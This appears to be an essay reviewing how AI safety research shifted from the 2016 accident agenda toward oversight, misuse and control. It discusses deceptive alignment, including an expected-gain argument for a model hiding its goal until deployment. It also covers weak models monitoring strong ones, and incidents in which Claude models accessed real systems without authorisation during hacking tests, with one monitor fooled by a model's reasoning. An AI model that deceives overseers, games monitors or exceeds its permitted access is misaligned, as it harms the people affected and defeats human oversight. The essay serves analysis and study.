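Researchers have largely solved one of the two parts of the 2016 problem. An agent can now learn what people want from far fewer judgements than it takes actions, as long as people can recognise good work. Even then, it can exploit mistakes in its reward model. The other part was to make quick judgements agree with what careful inspection would find. RLHF does this poorly when the people giving feedback can't inspect the work carefully, and debate and AI assistants have helped on only some tasks.

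Meanwhile, researchers changed their assumptions about the system they were supervising. The 10% test works only if the episodes with a visible reward are typical of the rest. If the agent breaks vases in 5% of all episodes, it will then break them in about 5% of the inspected ones. But an agent that can tell when someone is inspecting might break no vases in those episodes and break one in each of the rest. Inspectors would then measure a rate of 0% when the true rate was 90%. Inspecting more episodes in the same way wouldn't help until almost none were left unobserved.

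Debate already allowed for agents that lie, and relied on an opponent to expose them. By 2022, Bowman and colleagues explicitly wanted oversight to work when models are "acting intentionally to mislead us". They noted that debate suits this purpose because a model that has to defend a wrong answer will try to mislead the judge, which gives people practice with deception even if the model is normally helpful.

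In *The Singapore Consensus*, an agenda based on a meeting of more than 100 participants from 11 countries, Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) treated scalable oversight as part of controlling very powerful systems that may actively undermine attempts to control them. The cleaning robot's supervisor in 2016, by contrast, had mainly been short of time. Song, Xue and colleagues warned that debate and giving overseers more computing power might not work for superhuman systems. Their priorities included using trusted weaker models to monitor untrusted stronger ones, and estimating how likely several imperfect methods are to succeed together. In a 2026 experiment of this kind by Overman and Bayati, weaker overseers restrained a more capable agent designed to be misaligned.

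## How far did the field move away from accidents, and why?

AI laboratories' published plans and policies moved far from accidents, while peer-reviewed research moved much less. Part of the apparent change is just in the label, because researchers kept working on some of the problems from 2016 after others stopped calling that work "safety".

### Four agendas compared

John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, also helped write a successor, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021). *Unsolved Problems* divided machine learning (ML) safety into robustness, monitoring, alignment and external safety. External safety means using ML to counter risks in how people handle AI systems, such as cyberattacks.

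Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) is a plan for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. It names four areas of risk: misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. The *Singapore Consensus*, also from 2025, instead sorts research by stage: assessing a system's risks, developing it, and controlling it once it is in use.

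The table matches each problem from 2016 with the closest main heading or method in the later agendas. A problem without its own heading may still appear in the details of those agendas.

| Problem in 2016 | 2021 roadmap | Google DeepMind's plan, 2025 | Singapore agenda, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Alignment | Misalignment | Specification and validation |
| Reward hacking | Alignment | Misalignment | Specification and validation |
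| Scalable oversight | Alignment and monitoring | Amplified oversight | Scalable oversight, as part of control |
| Safe exploration | No close match | Mistakes | No close match |
| Distributional shift | Robustness to rare events, and monitoring | Robust training and uncertainty estimation | Design and verification |

Only scalable oversight still had a recognisable name in 2025. Distributional shift had become a larger problem by 2021, when Hendrycks and his co-authors asked for systems that could withstand once-in-a-century events. They cited the 2010 Flash Crash, in which automated trading programs overreacted to odd market movements and briefly wiped out a trillion dollars of stock value. They also noted that a self-driving car has to ignore a stop sign printed on a shirt. They wanted tests with "wild" shifts that cause large drops in accuracy, because cars trained on enormous amounts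 of driving data still could not handle such cases.

The larger change was a new concern with adversaries. Amodei and colleagues had left misuse and security to other researchers. Hendrycks and colleagues included both, turning partway through their chapter on robustness "from unpredictable accidents to carefully crafted and deceptive threats." They wanted monitoring to catch malicious users as well as faults, and to find backdoors, hidden behaviours that an attacker has planted in a model.

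By 2025 DeepMind's technical plan concentrated on misuse and misalignment. To address misalignment, it proposes better oversight and training, which should produce a model that does what people intend, and monitoring and limits on access, which should reduce the harm if it doesn't. Side effects and reward hacking fit under misalignment, so they stayed within the plan. A robot putting a wet mop in an electrical socket fits better under mistakes, which DeepMind lists as a risk but doesn't concentrate on. The focus therefore moved away mainly from harm that a system causes unknowingly.

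The Singapore agenda is closer to the 2015 priorities document by Stuart Russell and colleagues than to *Concrete Problems*. Like that document, it separates verification from validation and adds control. The resemblance is no coincidence, since Russell and Max Tegmark sat on the agenda's planning committee.

### The same research with a new purpose

Some research also kept its methods but changed its purpose. A year after the 2021 roadmap, *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) presented nearly the same four research areas as ways to reduce existential risk, meaning the risk of permanently losing humanity's long-term potential. Its example was anomaly detection, which *Concrete Problems* had proposed as a way for a speech recogniser to notice unfamiliar noise. Hendrycks and Mazeika suggested that anomaly detectors could also catch people using a model for weapons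 research, and might one day detect deception by the model itself.

They measured reliability in "nines". If a system succeeds with probability p, it has

k = −log₁₀(1 − p)

nines. The robot that breaks a vase in 5% of its runs has 1.3 nines, and a better one that breaks a vase in 1% has 2. Each further nine makes failures ten times rarer.

The owner of the vase will eventually decide that the cleaning robot is reliable enough. Hendrycks and Mazeika argued that no level of reliability is enough for an existential risk, because nobody can recover from even one failure. If such a disaster has a constant 1% chance of happening each year, it will happen after 100 years on average, and cutting the chance to 0.1% extends that to 1,000 years. They acknowledged that the constant rate is a simplification, but the example shows why people worried about extinction might not be satisfied with reducing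 ordinary accidents to a tolerable rate, which was a good goal for a cleaning robot.

### Counting the papers

Agendas show what a few prominent researchers wanted others to study, and counts of papers give a better idea of what people did study. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, reviewed 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers, which they selected from 2,783 search results and references. They sorted the risks into eight types. From most to least common, these were:

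1. noise and outliers in the data
2. lack of monitoring
3. misspecified systems
4. lack of control enforcement
5. unsafe exploration
6. adversarial attacks
7. changing data distributions
8. undesirable behaviour, including a system's resistance to correction

The list closely resembles the work of 2016. Safe reinforcement learning was one of four clusters in the papers' vocabulary, and the concern closest to the maximizer came last. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh concluded that safety research is broader than the public debate about existential risk suggests.

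Their method somewhat favoured this result. They searched for the words "safe", "robust" and "align", so they were bound to find work on robustness, including papers on much older kinds of classifier. They left out most preprints and all posts on forums about long-term risk. Their search also ended in November 2023, before the largest increase in safety papers.

In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) used language models to classify the abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of that year's papers) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). The numbers of papers in the table were calculated from the published shares.

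| Topic | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability, the study of how models work inside | 55.9% (19 papers) | 32.5% (about 417) |
| Robustness, defence, capability control and threat modelling | 18% (about 6) | 60% (about 770) |
| Agent foundations, the theory of idealized agents | 17.6% (6) | 0.6% (about 8) |

The collapse of agent foundations is less dramatic than it looks, because the number of papers rose from about six to about eight while the rest of the field grew faster. The field had only 34 papers in 2020, so one paper more or less would have changed that year's share by three percentage points. As a share of all papers the conferences accepted, agent foundations fell by roughly half.

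The name of the rising group is also misleading. Over the six years it contains 1,206 papers, of which 422 are about red-teaming, or deliberately attacking a model to find its weaknesses. Another 398 are about alignment training, which includes learning from human feedback. Most of the 259 papers under threat modelling concern safeguards and general tests for harmful output. Only 28 of all 2,182 safety papers are mainly about dangerous capabilities, biological risk, scheming and deception, or ways to control an untrustworthy model. Conference papers therefore moved towards deliberate attacks, but hardly at all towards the catastrophes that dominate the public debate.

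### What counts as safety

Silva and Oduro deliberately used a narrow definition of safety, taken from the policies of leading AI developers and recent research agendas. It covers work on highly capable systems that people might misuse or lose control of. They put work on the robustness of ordinary image classifiers, and most work on estimating a model's uncertainty, in a separate class for reliability. The definition therefore excludes much of the research on distributional shift from their count.

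Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller had classified many of the same papers using a broader definition of safety, based on the 2021 roadmap. Of 1,882 papers they had called safety, Silva and Oduro's method put only 27.3% in that class, with 31.0% in reliability, 32.1% in general machine learning, and the rest in ethics. The general machine learning papers include some on conservative reinforcement learning, which someone in 2016 might have classified as safe exploration.

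Nearly three quarters of the papers that counted as safety under a 2021 definition belonged to other subjects under the laboratories' definition. Comparing the two definitions can't show whether this kind of work grew or shrank.

Amodei himself used the example of an accident in which Google's photo software labelled pictures of Black people as gorillas. Under Silva and Oduro's definitions, research on that failure would normally count as ethics. They wrote their study to find out whether safety research deals with racism, and found that none of the 2,182 safety papers named Black communities in its abstract.

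Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh followed their 2025 review with *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), which compared 1,780 safety papers with 1,775 papers from two AI ethics conferences. This time the safety papers included preprints from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. Ethics researchers had long studied harms that were already happening, while safety researchers mainly took an "anticipatory approach", trying to reduce risks from what AI might become able to do.

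This suggests, but does not prove, that the laboratories and the researchers around them account for much of the drift. The second collection also runs to July 2025, and it compares safety with ethics rather than with earlier safety research. *Concrete Problems* itself looked ahead, since it studied minor problems that its authors expected to grow. But both the agendas and the counts indicate that the laboratories moved further than the conferences.

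### What Steinhardt came to think

Steinhardt, who worked on both the 2016 and the 2021 agendas, introduced a series of essays in early 2022 with *More Is Different for AI*, which contrasts two ways of thinking about risk. In the Engineering approach, researchers study existing systems for problems that are already serious, or that are minor but likely to get worse. In the Philosophy approach, they reason about very advanced systems, including through thought experiments such as Bostrom's paperclip maximizer.

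Steinhardt's description of the Engineering camp fits *Concrete Problems* well, though he didn't mention the paper. He wrote that the Engineering and Philosophy camps both expect badly specified objectives to become a bigger problem, but disagree more about unfamiliar situations. Someone from the Philosophy camp might see a self-driving car's mistakes as temporary, because more data will fix them. They would think it harder to ensure that a system behaves well in situations for which people could not provide training data even in principle.

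Steinhardt had started out mostly on the Engineering side. By 2022 he thought that most ML researchers seriously underrated Philosophy, and that Engineering itself gave them a reason to take thought experiments seriously. His argument went roughly as follows:

1. Making ML systems larger has repeatedly changed what they can do in kind, and not only in degree.
2. Further growth will therefore probably bring more such changes.
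3. Some future failures will then have no counterpart in any existing system, and may appear too quickly for researchers to wait and see.
4. A researcher who looks only at existing systems will miss those failures.

*Thought experiments provide a third anchor* (Steinhardt, 2022) argues for using thought experiments alongside the two usual guides, current ML systems and human beings. MIRI had made a similar argument in 2016, when it warned that very capable systems might fail in ways that weaker ones never show.

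A commenter on another essay in the series, *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different*, objected that all the evidence for sudden changes came from Engineering, and asked for a case where Philosophy had predicted better. Someone, apparently Steinhardt, replied that each approach has strengths and limits, estimated that the usual mixture in ML is 95% empirical work and 5% philosophy, and recommended something nearer to half and half. This doesn't really answer the commenter, because existing systems could be a poor guide to future ones without thought experiments being a good one.

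Steinhardt didn't give up on experiments either. His biggest disagreement with the Philosophy camp was that he thought well-chosen experiments on current systems could reveal a lot about future ones. His essays are good evidence that someone who helped write the accident agenda came to want more than it offered, but weak evidence about why other people moved.

### Pretrained models

Steinhardt's change of view probably had a lot to do with language models. The notes to his interview on a podcast from Imbue, an AI company, list GPT-3 and scaling laws as the work that had affected him most. Scaling laws are regular relationships between a model's size, training data and performance. Hendrycks and colleagues also cited the challenges of recent large models as a reason for their new roadmap.

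The timing also fits, since Silva and Oduro counted 160 safety papers in 2023 and 580 in 2024, soon after chat assistants became popular. Red-teaming is an obvious topic once anyone can attack a model by typing a message. Pretraining also made safe exploration less urgent for several years.

But the switch to pretrained models didn't make every old problem less important. Reward hacking got worse when developers began to train language models by reinforcement learning, and by 2026 the cheating was bad enough to spoil METR's measurements. Safe reinforcement learning was still a large part of the peer-reviewed work in late 2023, more than three years after GPT-3. The switch also doesn't explain why researchers began to plan for models that might work against their makers. GPT-3 made things up and wrote toxic text, but that alone gave little reason to suspect it of hiding its goals.

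### Ordinary engineering

Some accident research may have become part of normal engineering work. A 2024 MIT OpenCourseWare lecture on deep learning used *Concrete Problems* to introduce distributional shift, in which the data a model receives in use differs from its training data. The lecture taught this as something any competent engineer should know.

Robustness and safe exploration, though, may not have been "absorbed", because they had never been separate. *Concrete Problems* drew on about 170 existing papers, by the count in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024). Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh noted that research on safe reinforcement learning follows the principles of control theory and that research on robustness shares the aims of reliability engineering. Amodei's group had gathered several older lines of work under the name "safety", and that work could continue without the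 name when the laboratories narrowed its meaning.

This account covers two of the five problems well, but it doesn't cover negative side effects. General penalties on impact remained a speciality of a few safety researchers, and ordinary engineers didn't take them up.

A problem can also remain unsolved after engineers take it over. Hendrycks and colleagues argued that companies have reason to make their products fairly robust, but usually not to prepare them for rare events outside past experience. They also doubted that methods from conventional software would carry over. A programmer can often repair an ordinary program with a few lines of code, whereas a neural network consists of millions of learned numbers that nobody can read or patch in that way. Two of these colleagues had themselves presented accidents as an engineering problem in 2016.

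### What carried over from the toy worlds

Researchers might also have lost interest because lessons from small simulated worlds didn't hold for real systems. There is little direct evidence for this, and the record is mixed.

Amodei's hope that work on simple systems would shed light on later ones was reasonable with respect to the failures themselves, which carried over rather well. The boat that circled in a lagoon to collect points exploited its scoring system, much as a language model does when it rewrites the scoring program. Agents that kept running right after the coin had moved showed a problem that people now worry about in far larger models.

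The remedies did worse. Impact penalties, for example, needed a harmless default action and a way to predict consequences, both of which are built into a gridworld.

Learning from human comparisons is a clear exception, because it carried over from toy worlds to a deployed system. It began with Atari games and simulated robots, and OpenAI later used it to train InstructGPT. The toy worlds alone therefore don't explain why the field moved on. The remedies that failed to carry over often relied on something only a toy world provides, such as a complete list of possible states. Learning from comparisons relied on a person who could recognise good work, which people can also do outside the laboratory.

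### Learned goals and deception

*Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019) offered a theory of how a well-meant training process could produce a hostile system. Training searches through possible models for one that scores well, and the model it finds may itself search through possible actions for those that best serve some goal. The paper called such a model a mesa-optimizer and pointed out that its goal need not match the objective function used to train it.

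Even if the objective function is right, the model may have learned a different goal that scored equally well in training. This is goal misgeneralization in a model that plans. The 2016 scheme implies that better data would help.

The most worrying case in the theory is deceptive alignment, in which a model with a different goal knows that it is in training and behaves well so that nobody will change it. Suppose it could gain 1 unit of what it wants by misbehaving now, after which further training would remove the goal. If it waits until people put it to use, it can gain 100. Waiting is the better plan if

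100 × p > 1,

where p is the chance that its goal survives until then. Even a 2% chance is enough.

More varied training helped in CoinRun because the agent that ran to the right did badly on levels where the coin was somewhere else. A deceptive model would recognise such a level as a test and collect the coin, so its developers would see it behave just like a model with the intended goal. This argument assumes a model that plans far ahead and compares expected gains, which makes something very like a maximizer central to the subject again, this time as a product of training.

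Much in later agendas resembles this theory. Hendrycks and colleagues asked for research on "competent errors", such as a digital assistant that knows how to book a flight but chooses the wrong destination. Hendrycks and Mazeika listed deception and power-seeking among their hazards. They reasoned that smarter agents are better at deceiving, and that an agent with many tasks has a reason to acquire power because power helps with most of them. In the same period, researchers on scalable oversight began to design methods for overseeing models that deliberately mislead people.

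However, the 2019 paper offered a mechanism and a vocabulary for a concern that already existed. MIRI had listed deception of a system's operators as a research topic in 2016, and the 2018 debate proposal relied on one AI to expose another's lies.

Learned optimization also seems to have had little effect on the conferences. Silva and Oduro counted 14 papers in six years that were mainly about scheming and deception, and three about models that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave. These figures probably understate its influence, because Silva and Oduro left out workshops, preprints and company reports and gave each paper only one main topic. Some of the 761 papers on interpretability may have been partly about finding hidden goals. Still, learned optimization explains the direction of the laboratories' long-term plans much better than it explains the hundreds of papers on red-teaming.

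### Misuse and dangerous capabilities

Laboratory policy changed more completely than any research agenda did. Silva and Oduro describe the safety frameworks that leading developers publish, which set out when a company must add safeguards or hold a model back. The frameworks differ in name and structure but focus on the same three dangers: weapons of mass destruction, offensive hacking and loss of control. Each sets thresholds for a model's capabilities. The Singapore agenda gives a similar example of a risk that a company might find unacceptable, a model that could substantially help people carry out cyberattacks.

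A capability threshold measures what a model can do rather than how often it causes accidents. A model could cross a threshold because it can help design a weapon when asked, even if it never does anything its users didn't intend. An agent that deletes a customer's files in one of every hundred jobs regularly causes accidents without necessarily crossing any threshold. A company that organises its safety work around such thresholds therefore has less reason to count ordinary accidents, even if it takes them seriously elsewhere.

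This explains much of what the laboratories now test, but it came too late to have started the change. Hendrycks and colleagues had already added misuse to the agenda in 2021, while Silva and Oduro, following earlier accounts, date safety's rise within institutions to 2023. Silva and Oduro also argue that the frameworks influence which research gets funded and published. The conference papers give this only limited support, since 11 are mainly about dangerous capabilities and one is about biological risk. Red-teaming fits the argument better because it deals with attackers, but chat assistants would have given researchers a reason to study attacks even without the frameworks.

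Two of the frameworks Silva and Oduro discuss still cover some harms that don't involve an attacker. The chip company NVIDIA covers large-scale unlawful discrimination, which triggers a review by an independent ethics committee. The AI developer Cohere includes "harm in ordinary, non-malicious use", which would cover accidents like the cleaning robot's.

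## Was "accident" the right description of these failures?

"Accident" was a fair description of the technical faults that the 2016 researchers wanted to study, but it explains little about why people deploy faulty systems. Researchers in policy and ethics argued that the word obscures the role of companies, users and institutions in a failure. MIRI's researchers also talked about accidents, but argued that an engineer's usual defences against them will fail when a capable machine searches for gaps in those defences.

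### Accident, misuse and structure

Zwetsloot and Dafoe noted in *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019) that the prevailing approach was to divide AI risks into accidents and misuse. They objected that both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm, either a person with bad intentions or a system that misbehaves. They wanted analysts to look at structure too, meaning the incentives and surroundings that push people towards risky choices.

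Zwetsloot and Dafoe classified risks by what would have to change to prevent the harm. Preventing misuse means changing a malicious person's motives or access to the technology, while preventing an accident means changing an engineer's patience, competence or caution. A risk is structural if changing any one person's behavior would leave it about the same. They compared structural risks to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off.

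Their historical example was the First World War. European railways ran on interlocking schedules, so governments had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, and some historians think this helped cause the war. The trains ran as designed and nobody misused them. AI could affect nuclear deterrence in a similar way. If it became good enough at tracking hidden submarines and missiles, a country might fear losing its weapons to a surprise attack and escalate early in a crisis, even if no AI system was used in the fighting.

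*Concrete Problems* doesn't help with a case like this and wasn't meant to. Amodei and colleagues were writing about harmful behaviour by machine-learning systems, and the submarine tracker works perfectly. Competition matters more to their agenda when it leads to the kind of accident they wanted to prevent.

### A car crash and a cancer adviser

In March 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a woman who was crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona. Commentators first blamed the car's vision. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, investigators later found that the car had detected her early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad next to its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering cuts to the self-driving unit.

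*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe, compares three of the five problems with real failures. Raji and Dobbe treat the same crash as a safe exploration problem, because Uber was testing an unfinished system on public roads to collect data. Uber relied on a human operator to take over if necessary, but the operator was looking at a phone. Managers could have checked afterwards how their operators behaved, but rarely did. Raji and Dobbe report that the US National Transportation Safety Board blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture".

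Raji and Dobbe write that the car's software didn't identify the pedestrian, who was outside a crosswalk, while Zwetsloot and Dafoe write that it detected her in time. Both could be right if the car detected an object without recognising a person. Either way, the 2016 vocabulary describes the car's part in the crash fairly well but hardly covers the managers' part. Having a person oversee a learning system was one of the standard suggestions, but the five problems don't explain why a company would set up such oversight and then neglect it.

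Structure doesn't fully explain the crash either. By Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test, one engineer who insisted on leaving the emergency braking on might have saved the woman's life. Their argument is stronger for Uber's testing programme as a whole than for this crash, since a team under the same pressure could have skipped a different precaution a month later.

Raji and Dobbe illustrate scalable oversight with a treatment adviser based on IBM's Watson, in which the M. D. Anderson Cancer Center in Houston invested $62 million over five years. Privacy laws prevented access to patients' records, so Watson learned from medical guidelines and journal articles. Its advice was often too general to be useful, and the system adapted badly to new discoveries. In 2018 regulators approved a drug for tumours with a particular mutation after results from 55 patients, four of whom had lung cancer. Doctors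 revised their lung cancer guidelines, but four patients would have been too few to change Watson's recommendations.

This is a good example of the 2016 worry about substitutes for an objective that is too hard to evaluate. It is a weaker example of an accident, because no doctor trusted the adviser enough to use it on a real patient. Raji and Dobbe also give the failure to adapt as a reason the project ended, but the article they cite for its end appeared in 2017, before the drug was approved. The more useful lesson is that the hospital could have decided not to use machine learning for this job. IBM had more success with genetic data, which is structured and consistently recorded.

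Raji and Dobbe also objected to treating the designer's intention as the standard. A company may train a face-recognition system on millions of people's photographs without their consent, and the system may do exactly what the company wants. This is not an accident under the 2016 definition, but the people in the photographs may still have a complaint. Amodei and colleagues would presumably have answered that they had explicitly left privacy to others, along with fairness, security and misuse. That is a fair defence of the paper, but not of treating its list of problems as a complete account of AI safety.

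### Safety as a property of the whole system

Safety engineers had been arguing about failures like Uber's for decades. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argues that safety is a property of a whole system, including its operators and managers, and that a part can be reliable without being safe where it is used. One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999 even though no part had broken. When the craft unfolded its legs, sensors in them probably gave a brief false signal of the kind engineers knew to expect. The software registered this as a landing and shut off the engines while the craft was still in the air.

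Leveson treats safety as a problem of control. A controller, which may be a program, a driver or a manager, gives instructions to a process, receives feedback about it, and keeps a model of its current state. Accidents happen when the instructions no longer keep the process within safe limits, often because the controller's model is wrong.

An analyst using her method starts from the losses that must not happen and works back to the conditions that could lead to them. For the cleaning robot, one such loss is an electric shock, and the dangerous condition is a wet mop near a live socket. The analyst would look at how the robot learns to mop, but also ask whether the building manager could cut the power during cleaning and whether anybody reads the robot's fault reports.

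The sociologist Charles Perrow was more pessimistic. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, he argued that systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled will eventually have serious accidents, however careful their operators are. A system is interactively complex if its parts affect each other in ways that operators can't foresee, and tightly coupled if trouble spreads before anyone can step in. Perrow also thought that extra safety devices can make things worse by adding complexity. He concluded that society should give up some technologies, including nuclear power, whereas Leveson thinks better design and management can prevent such accidents.

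*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) later applied system safety to the *International AI Safety Report*. This approach would have helped with Uber's managers, but it is much harder to test than the 2016 proposals. Researchers could try impact penalties and CPO in simulated worlds and see where they failed. Explanations based on organisations or competition rarely fail so clearly, because nearly every accident happens in an organisation with deadlines and rivals.

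### Does "accident" excuse anyone?

The AI researcher David Krueger (2023) argued in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* that "accident" makes a disaster sound unpredictable when the risk was obvious and people didn't take it seriously enough. He thought "misuse" was wrong too, because almost nobody wants to destroy the world. He expected the danger to come mostly from somewhat selfish people who accept a risk to everyone for a large benefit to themselves.

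Several readers replied that people get blamed for accidents all the time. Rohin Shah gave the example of the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. He thought "structural" sounded more like an excuse, since it suggests that no particular person or company was at fault, and Krueger called this a good point. Steven Byrnes noted that President Carter's commission on the "accident" at Three Mile Island assigned plenty of blame. But Olivier Coutu pointed out that people who work on road safety are giving up the word "accident", for much the same reason as Krueger.

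Part of this is just a disagreement about what the word "accident" means. But Krueger also wrote that "a known side-effect is not an accident", which is a real problem for some of the methods in the accident agenda. A designer might use constrained RL to limit a robot to breaking a vase in 5% of its runs. The designer doesn't want any particular vase broken but has accepted that rate, and the vase's owner could reasonably ask who chose it.

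Krueger didn't extend his complaint to *Concrete Problems*, where he thought the distinction was "likely a useful simplification". The paper needed to show that AI can do harm without anyone intending it, and the word "accident" was adequate for that.

### A machine that looks for the gaps

Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, compared AI safety to computer security in his talk at Google. His argument has roughly these steps:

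1. A program may have a dozen flaws, none of which causes much trouble in ordinary use.
2. Chance will rarely combine them in a harmful way, but an intelligent attacker may find all twelve and use them together.
3. A capable AI searches a very large space of plans for ones that score well, and the highest scores often lie in strange cases that its designers never imagined.
4. The search can therefore lead it to the flaws in its constraints much as an attacker's would, even if the AI has no hostile purpose.
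5. A low failure rate under ordinary conditions is then poor evidence of safety.

Soares called trying to outsmart an arbitrarily intelligent adversary "a losing game", and wanted systems with no reason to look for gaps in their safeguards. Eliezer Yudkowsky made a related distinction in a 2017 dialogue, "Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia". Ordinary paranoia means imagining attacks and blocking each one, while a security mindset means seeking a design whose safety depends on as few assumptions as possible.

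A practice that Soares attributed to NASA shows the difference in numbers. Three teams write the same software separately, and the spacecraft follows the majority. Suppose each version is wrong in 1% of situations, independently of the others. The majority is then wrong in about

3 × 0.01² = 0.03%

of situations, which is excellent protection against random faults. Now suppose a planner would score higher wherever the majority is wrong. As with reward hacks, a longer search is more likely to find one: ten thousand random tries would succeed 95% of the time, and a clever search would need fewer.

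The security argument therefore depends on the system optimizing strongly and having something to gain from the gap. Ordinary engineering could be good enough for the weak agents of 2016. Later events give the argument some support, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face were deliberately investigating how their scoring program worked.

The essay *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* makes a similar argument. Someone building a bridge knows what the bridge has to do in every situation that matters. Nobody could specify this for an AI that founds and runs a company, because much of its value would come from doing things nobody had thought of. A long list of prohibitions wouldn't solve the problem, because an AI that obeys only the letter of the list will find loopholes. For an AI that obeys the spirit, "Don't do bad things" would work as well as 300 pages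 of rules.

The essay was a reply to Joshua Achiam, who had helped develop CPO and Safety Gym. Achiam wanted detailed documents listing required behaviours and acceptable errors. He called the refusal to learn from other fields' safety practices "one of the dumbest mistakes" that a group of very smart people had ever made.

One reader suggested Leveson's methods as a solution. Engineers using them need to specify only the outcomes they can't accept and the conditions that make those outcomes possible, rather than everything a system does. For instance, if lightning must never strike a device, its designers should make sure the device isn't outdoors during a thunderstorm. The advice is sensible, but the example leaves out the difficulty that worries MIRI, because lightning doesn't search for the device.

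The essay describes high-reliability engineering practices as "the bare minimum" for a system that has to work the first time in a new situation, but says that nobody understands advanced AI well enough to apply them. Achiam's critics therefore disagree with him more about whether a written specification can make such a system reliable than about whether it needs to be reliable.

### Anthropic's July 2026 disclosure

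On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that three Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during tests of their hacking skills. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the company had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access. But they could reach the internet, because Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment, had misunderstood each other.

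The 2016 description fits the basic facts. Nobody intended the harm, and the test was badly set up. The models also underestimated the probability that their targets were real, which resembles the errors of ignorance behind the problems of safe exploration and distributional shift. In July Anthropic mostly blamed the test, calling the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of alignment. (A harness is the software through which a model works.) This explanation suggests some easy remedies. Anthropic thought the models probably wouldn't have gone onto the internet if the instructions had clearly listed which systems were part of the exercise.

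System safety is better at explaining why nobody noticed. Anthropic wrote that carefully checking the internet connections beforehand, or monitoring the logs live, would have helped reveal the problem sooner. According to a letter from the office of US Representative Casar, the earliest of the three incidents went undetected for roughly three months, and Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. In Leveson's terms, the people in charge had a false model of the process and didn't use the feedback that would have corrected it, which is much the same mistake Uber's managers had made.

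The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* similarly traces the problem to the supply chain for evaluations, since one partner had built all the tests involved. Perrow's theory fits less well, because a wrong network setting is not a very complex interaction and the runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours, which left time for someone to step in. Competition may have made the companies less careful, but Anthropic's July account doesn't discuss it.

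Krueger's objection also applies to part of the case. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) confirms that the models were "intentionally running without cyber safeguards", so that the tests would measure what they could do. Anthropic knew that this was safe only if the environment contained the models, and it chose to rely on the environment without knowing that the models could get out of it.

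In September Anthropic revised its explanation. It had found a fourth incident, from January, which its first search of about 141,000 records had missed. It also regretted making such strong claims about what the models believed based only on what the models wrote. It now identified two faults in the models themselves. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing. The other was recklessness, a willingness to do harm to finish a task.

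The evidence was strongest for the model Claude Mythos 5. Researchers reran it from various points in the original record, changing what it saw to make it clearer that the environment was real. This made it more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but didn't meaningfully change its actions until the evidence was unambiguous. Better information would therefore have helped less than the July account suggested. In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

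The security description is useful here because safeguards that assume honest mistakes are poorly suited to a model that explains away its reasons to stop. Anthropic found that one of its new types of monitor, which reads a model's reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning persuaded the monitor that the environment was simulated. Likewise, NASA's three programs would be no safer than one if they all shared the same error.

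The comparison with an attacker is imperfect, however. The models reached the internet through an open connection and didn't have to break out. Anthropic found no sign that they tried to evade oversight or pursued any goal beyond the assigned exercise. They were also instructed to look for weaknesses, so the exercise can't show whether they would do so during ordinary work. METR has agreed to investigate independently. Until it reports, most of the evidence about the models' reasoning comes from Anthropic, which built them and ran the tests.

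## Do later doubts about maximizers bring the accident agenda back?

Later doubts about maximizers revive the accident agenda's concern with ordinary mistakes, but they don't make all five of its problems more important. Since 2019 several writers have argued that advanced AI need not pursue one fixed goal and may instead be a collection of tools or an agent that blunders. If they are right, safe exploration and distributional shift deserve more attention. Yet the researchers who most directly measured erratic failure recommended more work on reward hacking and badly specified goals, the part of the 2016 agenda that draws most on the idea of a maximizer.

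### Services instead of an agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued that the maximizer began as an idealized model of human decision makers and is a poor guide to machines. Companies build AI systems to perform tasks, which he called services. He expected services to eventually cover almost everything people want done, including developing new services.

Drexler's main example is translation. A translator might have superhuman knowledge of history and chemistry, but it would still take in one text and put out another. Optimizing it further for quality and efficiency would concentrate its computing on that text, so he saw little reason to model it as an agent with plans for the world's future. He also argued that a system made of many maximizers need not itself maximize anything.

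Drexler thought that automating AI research made conventional risks more urgent, and he listed unpredictable failures first. He favoured thorough testing before release and models that predict what people would approve of. He still wanted some theory about maximizing agents, because people would want systems that plan and act, and somebody had to work out how to give them bounded tasks.

In *Reframing Superintelligence + LLMs + 4 Years*, Drexler judged that his model fitted reality quite well, although language models were very different from anything he had expected. His claim that general agents offer no compelling extra value looks weaker. One critic pointed out that an agent that earns money without supervision is obviously useful to anyone who wants to get rich. Reward hacking can also happen in bounded tasks. A translation model rewarded by a learned judge can exploit the judge's mistakes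 even in a single sentence.

### AI as an ordinary technology

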